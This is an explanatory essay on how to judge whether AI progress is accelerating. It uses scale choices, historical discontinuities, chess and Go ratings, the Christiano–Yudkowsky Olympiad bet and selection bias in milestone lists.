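# Is AI progress accelerating? How to tell a real capability trend from selected examples

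## What it means for progress to be continuous and accelerating

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people otherwise do with their minds, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Progress in AI means change over time in what those systems can do. Some people think this progress has stalled, while others think it is accelerating and usually point to a list of striking achievements or a chart with a rising line.

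Whether AI progress is accelerating matters for safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the speed-up in AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But people who follow the field closely have disagreed about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recommended an essay on whether progress was slowing down, since no big laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete from the same debate, concluded that progress was continuing and maybe even accelerating. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field,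 later dated the start of a faster trend to April 2024, eight months before Willison's post.

These people were partly talking about different things. The essay was mostly about whether making models bigger still worked, while Epoch AI's trend is about test scores, whatever produced them. Much of the argument about acceleration has the same problem, so it helps to define some terms first.

### The terms

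A narrow advance is an improvement in one kind of task, such as chess, regardless of progress in others. Open-ended competence is the ability to do work whose goal, steps and standard of success nobody has fully specified in advance, such as finding out why a shop is losing customers and fixing the problem. People can easily mistake one for the other. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay published on Second Thoughts in about 2023, Steve Newman recalls that in the early days of computing people assumed a machine would have to master "thinking" to play chess, because the only chess players they knew of were people. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs using methods that had very little to do with general intelligence.

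A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A milestone is an achievement recorded as a single dated event, such as the first program to beat a world champion. The same improvement can look gradual when tracked by scores and sudden when tracked by milestones. If a chess program gains fifty rating points every year while the human champion stays at the same level, a chart of its ratings will show a steady climb, but a list of milestones may show nothing for decades until the program beats the champion.

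Most of the systems in this dispute are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 2024, as the first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that within the same few months, developers gave models more computing power to use while answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and had models write out their intermediate steps. Anyone who credits "reasoning models" with a speed-up is therefore crediting all of these changes together.

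### Four short series

Whether progress is continuous, whether it is accelerating and whether it is broad are separate questions. Progress is continuous if it comes in steps that are small compared with the earlier trend. It accelerates if the rate of improvement rises on a stated scale. It is broad if it reaches many kinds of work. To illustrate the first two with made-up numbers, suppose someone measures a system's ability once a year for four years.

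| Yearly readings | Added each year | Multiplied each year by | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | steady | slowing |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | 2, 2, 2 | accelerating | steady |
| 10, 20, 60, 240 | 10, 40, 180 | 2, 3, 4 | accelerating | accelerating |
| 10, 11, 12, 60 | 1, 1, 48 | 1.1, 1.09, 5 | a jump | a jump |

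On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal increases, so the gap from 10 to 20 is as tall as the gap from 70 to 80. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, so the gap from 10 to 20 is as tall as the gap from 40 to 80. A quantity that doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, therefore curves upward on an ordinary scale and forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. Growth by the same factor each year is called exponential.

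Two people can look at the same exponential and disagree in good faith about whether it is accelerating. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) gives an example in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Over two years in the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and the impact was obvious. The network quadrupled both times, so the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

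Acceleration on a logarithmic scale is therefore a stronger claim. It requires the growth factor itself to rise, as in 10, 20, 60, 240. People in the field call this "superexponential" growth. Epoch AI applies this test to one of its measures, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. It takes the logarithm of the length before testing for acceleration, so steady doubling would not count.

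The last series contains a discontinuity. After two years of gaining one point a year, the system gains 48 in a single year, which is 48 years of progress at the old rate. The third series has a bigger step, from 60 to 240, but its growth factors are 2, 3 and 4, so someone who had watched the earlier years would have half expected it, whereas nobody watching 10, 11, 12 would have expected 60. The next section discusses how large a step has to be to count as a discontinuity.

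But four readings are very few. The first three series all begin 10, 20, so nobody could tell them apart after two years. Yearly readings also can't rule out a sudden jump between them. And a jump looks like acceleration until more data arrive. If the last series continues to 61 and 62, the old rate has resumed from a higher level, but if it continues to 300, the rate has changed too.

None of this shows whether progress is broad, because each series records one quantity. Suppose a system's chess score goes 10, 20, 60, 240 while its score for planning a research project stays at 10. The average goes 10, 15, 35, 125, which accelerates on both scales even though the planning score never changed. Newman makes a similar point about lists of achievements. Winning all four Grand Slam tennis tournaments is impressive, but it doesn't suggest that the player could soon win the Tour de France. In his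 view, the exams and short tasks that language models were passing in 2023 were many examples of one accomplishment, since they needed no context and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes. Models have since completed much larger tasks, but it is still a mistake to count one kind of success many times.

In real data too, acceleration may be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined in 2026, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, from a programming test called WeirdML that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so this is weak evidence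 of a steady rate, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the other three measures that AI is improving faster at everything.

So a narrow advance can in principle be both continuous and accelerating. To find out whether a particular advance is both, we have to look at its record.

### Kurzweil, Allen and the complexity brake

The best-known case for general acceleration is Kurzweil's. He argued that most forecasters take the current pace and extend it in a straight line, when the pace itself is doubling about every decade. On his reckoning the twenty-first century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. (A fixed ten-year doubling gives a little under 15,000, so the order of magnitude is right.)

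He attributes the acceleration to feedback. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. Besides a chart of historical milestones, his main evidence was a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Annual growth thus rose from about 26% to 41% and then to 100%, so the growth rate itself increased, as it does in the series 10, 20, 60, 240.

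Kurzweil claimed that progress is smooth, accelerating and very broad. He called the coming period of extremely rapid change the Singularity. He thought it would look like an abrupt break to people living through it, but wrote that mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture".

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, replied in 2011 with an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes at length. Allen's first objection was that Kurzweil's curve gets much of its shape from hardware, and running today's software faster does not make it smarter. Better software would require either a deep understanding of the human brain or some new kind of artificial intelligence, and Allen thought both would run into what he called the complexity brake. The work gets harder as scientists go deeper into a natural system, because they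 need more and more specialized knowledge and have to keep revising and extending their theories.

He also doubted that narrow advances would combine into more general ability. Children first acquire general knowledge of the world and then refine it with specific knowledge. AI researchers had mostly done the reverse, building systems with deep knowledge of one area and then trying to combine them, which had generally not worked.

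By 2010, Kurzweil was already answering arguments from the brain's complexity by pointing to the size of the genome. The NESS (2010), the site of a New England sceptics' society, reports his estimate that the human genome holds about 50 million bytes of information when compressed. If that is enough to specify a brain, the argument goes, the brain's design must be simpler than the finished organ looks. The NESS was not persuaded that faster tools would solve the remaining problems, because problems can get harder as fast as tools get better. It gave speech recognition as an example.

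Allen agreed that the brain is finite, and Kurzweil agreed that individual methods run out. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether research tools gain power faster than the next discovery gets harder. Suppose tools double in power every year. If the work needed for the next discovery also doubles each year, discoveries arrive at a constant pace. If the work grows by only 50% a year, the pace rises by a third each year, and if the work triples, the pace falls by a third. Neither man's argument establishes these growth rates. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, judged in its summary *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* that Allen gave too little support for his claims about the speed of research to settle the matter. The same seems true of Kurzweil, whose best data are about the price of calculation.

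Part of Allen's argument has not held up. Developers built today's most general systems by training language models on text about nearly everything and then specializing them, rather than by combining narrow systems. This is closer to the order Allen saw in children. The complexity brake could still be real, but we need measurements of how fast AI is improving to find out.

### What a checkable claim has to state

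Other people can check a claim of acceleration only if they know the quantity, scale, period, comparison rate and set of systems it refers to. Leaving out any of the other four causes as much trouble as leaving out the scale, which was discussed above.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favors revenue as a measure because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth is accelerating even on a logarithmic scale. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can change with prices or chip supply even when the models stay the same.

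The revenue figures also show why it matters which systems are counted. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. If one company starts at 10 and triples every year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40 to 190. The total grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.75-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

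METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate includes models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that scores jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise rose at an unchanged rate. He argues that this explanation no longer fits the data once the internal models are included.

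The period needs a beginning and an end, and enough length to include more than one or two models. Todd was asking about three months, and he warned that Mythos was a single data point that could be a fluke.

The size of a reported speedup can depend on which rate is used as the baseline. Epoch AI has published two comparisons using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. One splits the record by date and gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, a ratio of 1.9. The other splits it by type of model and gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the frontier since the first reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. Both are legitimate, but only the first compares one period with another.

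With all five parts filled in, "AI is improving faster than ever" becomes something like "The scores of frontier models from all companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 index points a year from April 2024 to the date of the analysis, compared with about 8 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024." Anyone with the scores can check that. Because the scale is an ordinary one, the claim also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the index as at the bottom. It leaves out "ever" because the index goes back only to December 2021. Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates from before 2023, which cover nearly half of the slower period.

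## What progress has looked like in single fields

Even a precise claim about the speed of AI progress is hard to judge without knowing how technologies usually improve. A sudden jump in AI is unremarkable if most technologies jump now and then, but needs a special explanation if hardly any do.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in things as different as bridges and explosives. To compare the jumps, the researchers divided the size of each by the yearly rate of progress before it, which gives how many years of progress at the previous rate each jump represented.

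By this measure, the jump in the series 10, 11, 12, 60 from the previous section equals 48 years of progress. AI Impacts (2019) then subtracts the time that actually passed, here one year, which leaves a discontinuity of 47 years. The subtraction matters when a record has long gaps. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes at once, the technology has returned to its old trend, so the method counts no discontinuity.

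AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. The trend in our made-up example rests on only three readings, so its jump would probably not count as robust.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Someone who read 10, 11, 12 as growth of about 9.5% a year would have expected 60 after about 18 years, which cuts the discontinuity from 47 years to 17. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was around 400 years early. But those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date, and by that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

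Across 38 trends in about 21 areas, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Many came from patchy records, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. Explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

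Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. That is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey on the forum LessWrong, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The survey assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

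Being famous turns out to be a poor guide. AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. It also found no ten-year jump from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with about 15% errors when its rivals were at about 25%. Computer vision researchers were stunned, but error rates in the contest had already been falling quickly. (The contest was only two years old, so there wasn't much of a trend to break.)

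In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at some point. In 14 of them, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity, or sudden jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the breakthrough material of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. So a jump may be a sign that faster progress is coming, rather than a one-off. Grace describes this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

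### Chess

Chess has an unusually long numerical record. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

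The Swedish Chess Computer Association ran chess programs against each other for decades and published the results. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that put ratings ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend. The largest jump came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238. Ratings had been rising by about 57 points a year, so that 303-point gain equaled a little over five years of progress in one year, which put the top rating about four years ahead of the trend.

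Part of this jump came from faster computers. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the average program gained 120 points when the association moved to much faster machines in 2008. Another rating list shows a smaller gain that year. Its best single-processor program gained 87 points, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2006 to 2021. These figures are taken from the list by rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*.

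The top chess program on the Swedish rating list gained 47 points a year in the 1990s, 62 in the 2000s and 35 in the 2010s. In 2010, someone could reasonably have argued that progress was accelerating, but it slowed over the next decade.

The answer also depends on the scale. Grace points out that as a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. But each gain of 50 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.33, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Elo ratings may also have a ceiling. Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, thinks no player or program will ever get past about 4000. Near-perfect players would draw most of their games, so further improvement would barely raise their ratings. The recent slowdown could therefore be partly an effect of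 the scale.

### Go

In the board game Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

Progress was much less even from year to year. In one series of matches, Go programs competed for prizes by beating strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but didn't change during a separate three-year period. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains some of this unevenness. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped, because Go programs couldn't use them to search deeper as chess programs did. In 2006 a new search method let programmers use many processors effectively, and late in 2014 they began to try deep neural networks.

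DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives approximate ratings for each version of AlphaGo and for Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs.

| Program | Approximate Elo rating | Specialized chips |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1900 | none |
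| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 3100 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3700 | 48 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | 4800 | 4 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | over 5000 | 4 Google AI chips |

For comparison, the World Economic Forum (2017) gave the rating of the best human player, Ke Jie, as about 3700.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the Lee Sedol match began, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the step from Crazy Stone to the first AlphaGo was smaller than it looked. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while one or two people had written many of its rivals. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Its smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage notes that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita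 had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by one year.

This is a good argument about the first AlphaGo, but progress in computer Go did speed up. Over the next two years the rating rose by another 1,900 points while the hardware shrank, so most of that gain probably came from better methods.

How fast AI progress in Go seems depends on where you start counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. They went from beating the European champion to beating the top-ranked player in 19 months.

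### The other domains in Grace's study

Grace's 2013 study covered six areas: games, Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together), splitting large numbers into their prime factors, physics simulations, operations research (such as planning production at the lowest cost) and machine learning.

| Area | Improvement | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5–15% a year in competitions | very uneven from problem to problem |
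| Factoring | about 5.5 more digits a year | fairly steady |
| Physics simulations | exponential growth in effective speed | about half from hardware |
| Operations research | speed doubled yearly for one class of problem | less consistent for other problems |
| Machine learning | smaller and smaller gains in accuracy | sharply slowing |

Most of these areas improved in small steps that looked fairly smooth over several years, and none showed the sort of general speed-up Kurzweil described. But the pattern in each area depends on the measure. Record factored numbers gained digits at a steady rate, which means the numbers themselves grew about 300,000-fold a year. That growth also wasn't a fair test of better methods, since people were using about ten thousand times as much computing on the record numbers as they had two decades earlier.

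Whether progress in machine learning seems to be accelerating depends on how it is measured. A program that goes from 50% to 60% accuracy gains more percentage points than one that goes from 90% to 95%, but the second program halves its errors. Grace argues that an extra point of accuracy in translation is probably worth more near the top, where the output becomes good enough to use. She concludes that whenever progress slows on one measure, it accelerates on some other measure. Which measure to use depends on what we want the system for.

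The choice of problem can matter even more. The time to solve one satisfiability problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, more than 16,000 times faster. On another problem in the same table, no solver finished within the 3,000-second limit in 1994, 1996, 1998 or 2001. Grace found that progress looked much faster on problems picked afterwards than on those used in competitions.

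Six areas are also a small sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022), which draws on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, places Grace's work among earlier studies of particular algorithms.

Progress in a field can speed up after a slow period. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that programs for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability, after which further gains were extremely slow. AI Impacts later attached a warning to Grace's results because machine learning had progressed faster since 2013. A forecast that extended the slowing curves would have missed most of the later progress, including the steeper trend in language models that Epoch AI dates to 2024.

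### How smooth progress produces sudden events

The Elo formula shows why steady progress can produce a sudden milestone. If the chess program from the previous section, which gains 50 points a year, starts 400 points below the world champion, its expected score per game rises from 9% to 50% after eight years and 91% after sixteen. Its rating rises no faster in the eighth year than in any other, but that is about when it starts winning matches and people start writing about it.

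Thresholds also make the date of a milestone somewhat arbitrary. IBM's Deep Blue, a computer built for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The top program on the Swedish list that year ran on an ordinary personal computer and was rated 2418. The highest rating ever reached by a human is 2882, according to Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers*, and programs on the Swedish list didn't pass that until 2006. Ratings from different pools of players don't match exactly, but the date we give for superhuman chess can still differ by about nine years depending on which computer we mean.

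Some of the ten large jumps in the AI Impacts study probably happened this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster and flying further, but this improvement didn't show up in the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when one first crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

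Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted the next such jump, in the speed record for sending a weapon across the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the record was bound to jump once a rocket had the range. With AI milestones, too, it helps to look for a quantity that was already rising before the event, such as a rating or the score on an easier version of the test. If that quantity kept rising at the same rate, the milestone is not evidence of acceleration.

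### How a total can speed up when no field does

Progress in a single field often follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow while people work out how to begin, fast once they have a method that works, and slow again as that method yields fewer improvements. Combining several of these curves can produce one that looks very different from any of them.

Suppose every field improves by 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 points in its first five years and then stops, so later fields improve no faster than earlier ones. The table shows the total improvement each year if researchers open one new field every year, and if they open one in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on.

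| Year | Total gain, one new field every year | Total gain, more new fields every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 50 |

With one new field a year, the total gain levels off at 10. With a growing number of new fields, it keeps rising, although each field still follows the same timetable. The total is accelerating on an ordinary scale because researchers are working on more things at once. (On a logarithmic scale it is slowing. It would take a number of new fields that doubled every year just to produce a steady exponential.)

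This kind of acceleration is real, and it benefits anyone who wants many different tasks done. But it lasts only while researchers keep opening new fields. If they opened none after the seventh year in the last column's scenario, the yearly gain would rise slightly to 52, then fall to 45, 20, 7 and finally zero. We also can't infer from this acceleration whether any particular kind of work is about to improve faster.

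A similar pattern can occur within one field, with each method following its own curve. Computer Go programs first used hand-written rules, then Monte Carlo tree search from 2006, then neural networks. Each new method arrived before or soon after progress with the previous one slowed, so the best programs kept improving for thirty years.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated at length whether to expect the most important advances in AI to follow their earlier trends.

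Christiano expects progress to be mostly continuous wherever many people are trying hard to improve something valuable. Before anybody builds a system that does a job extremely well, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly less well, and that system will already be worth a lot of money. People take the easy gains as they appear, so a huge one rarely remains. He expects big jumps mostly in neglected areas, and thinks AlphaGo was an example because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before DeepMind. His view allows for very rapid change, as long as the steps leading up to it are visible.

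Yudkowsky replies that smooth curves are much easier to find afterwards than to use in advance. Before the event, nobody knows which curve matters or where on it the important threshold lies. He often brings up human evolution. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but built on a similar plan, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability was another neglected area.

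So much depends on whether large jumps are really less common in crowded and valuable fields. The AI Impacts data somewhat support Christiano's view that they are. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. But nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with his view. The American government spent the equivalent of about $23 billion to get them, and they were still thousands of years ahead of the trend. They depended on newly discovered physics, and the two men disagree partly about whether anything comparable will happen in AI.

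Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they clearly differed, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano recorded their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at a contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

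In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet. Christiano later confirmed that the answer to the forecasting question was yes.

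Yudkowsky had given a gold medal only twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, and someone who had favored Christiano's by 9 to 1 should still favor it by 9 to 2. Even this shift is probably too large, because neither man had studied the question for long and both had thought a gold medal unlikely.

The result is also weaker evidence about continuity than it seems. Christiano wrote beforehand that this area had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little money, so his argument about crowded fields barely applied. An AI system had reached the silver standard in 2024, and gold is a threshold that a system may or may not cross depending on which problems come up. One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought a specialized program could have scored 35 points out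 of 42 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

Christiano thought a loss would be some evidence for an abrupt takeoff, in which AI becomes enormously more powerful in a very short time. He had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of one from 30% to 50%. But he wanted a larger set of bets, including some on questions closer to the real dispute, and the two hadn't been able to find any on which they clearly disagreed.

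## How lists of AI milestones are selected

One Olympiad medal can't show whether AI is accelerating, so people who think it is usually offer a list of achievements that get closer together toward the present. If whoever compiled the list found recent events more easily than old ones, it will look crowded near the end even if every item is true and progress didn't speed up. This is selection bias, an error that comes from choosing cases in a way connected with the result.

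People argued about whether progress in technology as a whole was accelerating long before they argued about language models. In 2005, Kurzweil charted milestones from several authors' lists and concluded that change was speeding up. The same year, the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted the entries in a different list and concluded that innovation had peaked in 1873.

### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's data

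Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", from his book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots turning points in the history of life and technology. Each dot's horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The gaps shrink from about two billion years near the origin of life to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and the dots lie close to a straight line.

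Kurzweil expected readers to object that he had picked events to fit his trend, so he plotted fifteen lists of events together, including lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The dots formed a thicker version of the same line, and he concluded that the trend did not depend on his own choices.

The data for this second chart came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. He first drew up 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the selection might be biased, so in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) he used 13 lists, 12 of them from other people. He grouped their 302 entries into 28 clusters running from the Big Bang to the internet.

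Modis also needed to measure how much change each milestone brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumed that all milestones were equally important. Under that assumption, change is inversely proportional to the gap between milestones, so his rising curve of change is another way of plotting the shrinking gaps. Those gaps depend on which events people put on their lists. Adding an event in the middle of a 100-year gap creates two 50-year gaps and doubles the measured change per milestone.

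The data were weakest for the twentieth century. Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's covered it, and his list scaled the history of the universe to a single year, so that each second represented nearly five centuries. Modis added the recent milestones himself, so the steepest part of the curve depends mostly on his judgment.

Modis was unhappy with how Kurzweil used his data. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says that one list reached him without dates, which he added himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. Some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others, so it added no evidence. Modis later counted only twelve of the fifteen as independent. Even those twelve could share a bias, since people who learned history from similar books tend to remember similar things.

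Modis also drew the opposite forecast from the same milestones. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them, and the S-curve fitted slightly better. The next milestones were due in about 2008, 2015 and 2018 if the exponential was right, whereas the S-curve implied that change had peaked around 1990 and that the next milestone was due in about 2033. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years later, Modis reported that none of the three milestones forecast from the exponential had appeared.

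This is a real test because he published the dates in advance. But he hadn't fixed what would count as a milestone, and he judged the results himself while having his own rival forecast. A supporter of Kurzweil could have nominated the smartphone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next one around 2050. That puts AI at least eight years before the date in his S-curve forecast and well after the first date in the exponential forecast.

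### Why the line ends at the present

Kevin Drum, a writer at the Washington Monthly, extended Kurzweil's line to the present. If the gap between turning points is always about half the time from then until now, turning points a week ago should have been a few days apart. Kevin Kelly discussed the extension on his site, The Technium, and argued that any chart of this type will place the explosion at the time the chart is drawn.

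In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension invalid because a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't continue into the future. He said he had used the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past, and had based his forecasts on other charts with an ordinary time axis. This is a good answer to Drum, but it leaves open whether the past acceleration is real or comes from how people make lists.

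Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Modis's 28 milestones don't follow an exponential at all. They fit a hyperbola almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and about one per thousand years in the year 29. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave nearly the same curve, with its end point in 2027. Korotayev thinks the pattern is a real regularity in history, but that the end point more likely marks the start of a slowdown than an explosion.

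The date 2029 is much less certain than the fit suggests. Moving the end point to 2000 shrinks the predicted gap between milestones in AD 29 by less than 2%, so the older events provide little evidence for one date over the other. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the recent milestones, which Modis chose himself.

### Huebner's decline

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) used a reference book by Bunch and Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. He took the 7,198 events that came after the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The number of events per person rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. He estimated that technology had already come 85% of the way to an economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

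Huebner's measure divides innovations by population, so it can fall even while the total number of innovations rises. His list has more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the population grew 3.77-fold between 1900 and 2000. If yearly innovations had doubled over that time, his measure would still have fallen by 47%.

Huebner's measure is reasonable if we want to know how hard it is for an average person to invent something. But much of the world's population growth was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to invent. Huebner saw this problem and also counted American patents per American resident, which peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* adds that this rate had halved by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999. The rate regained half of its loss in those fourteen years, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit.

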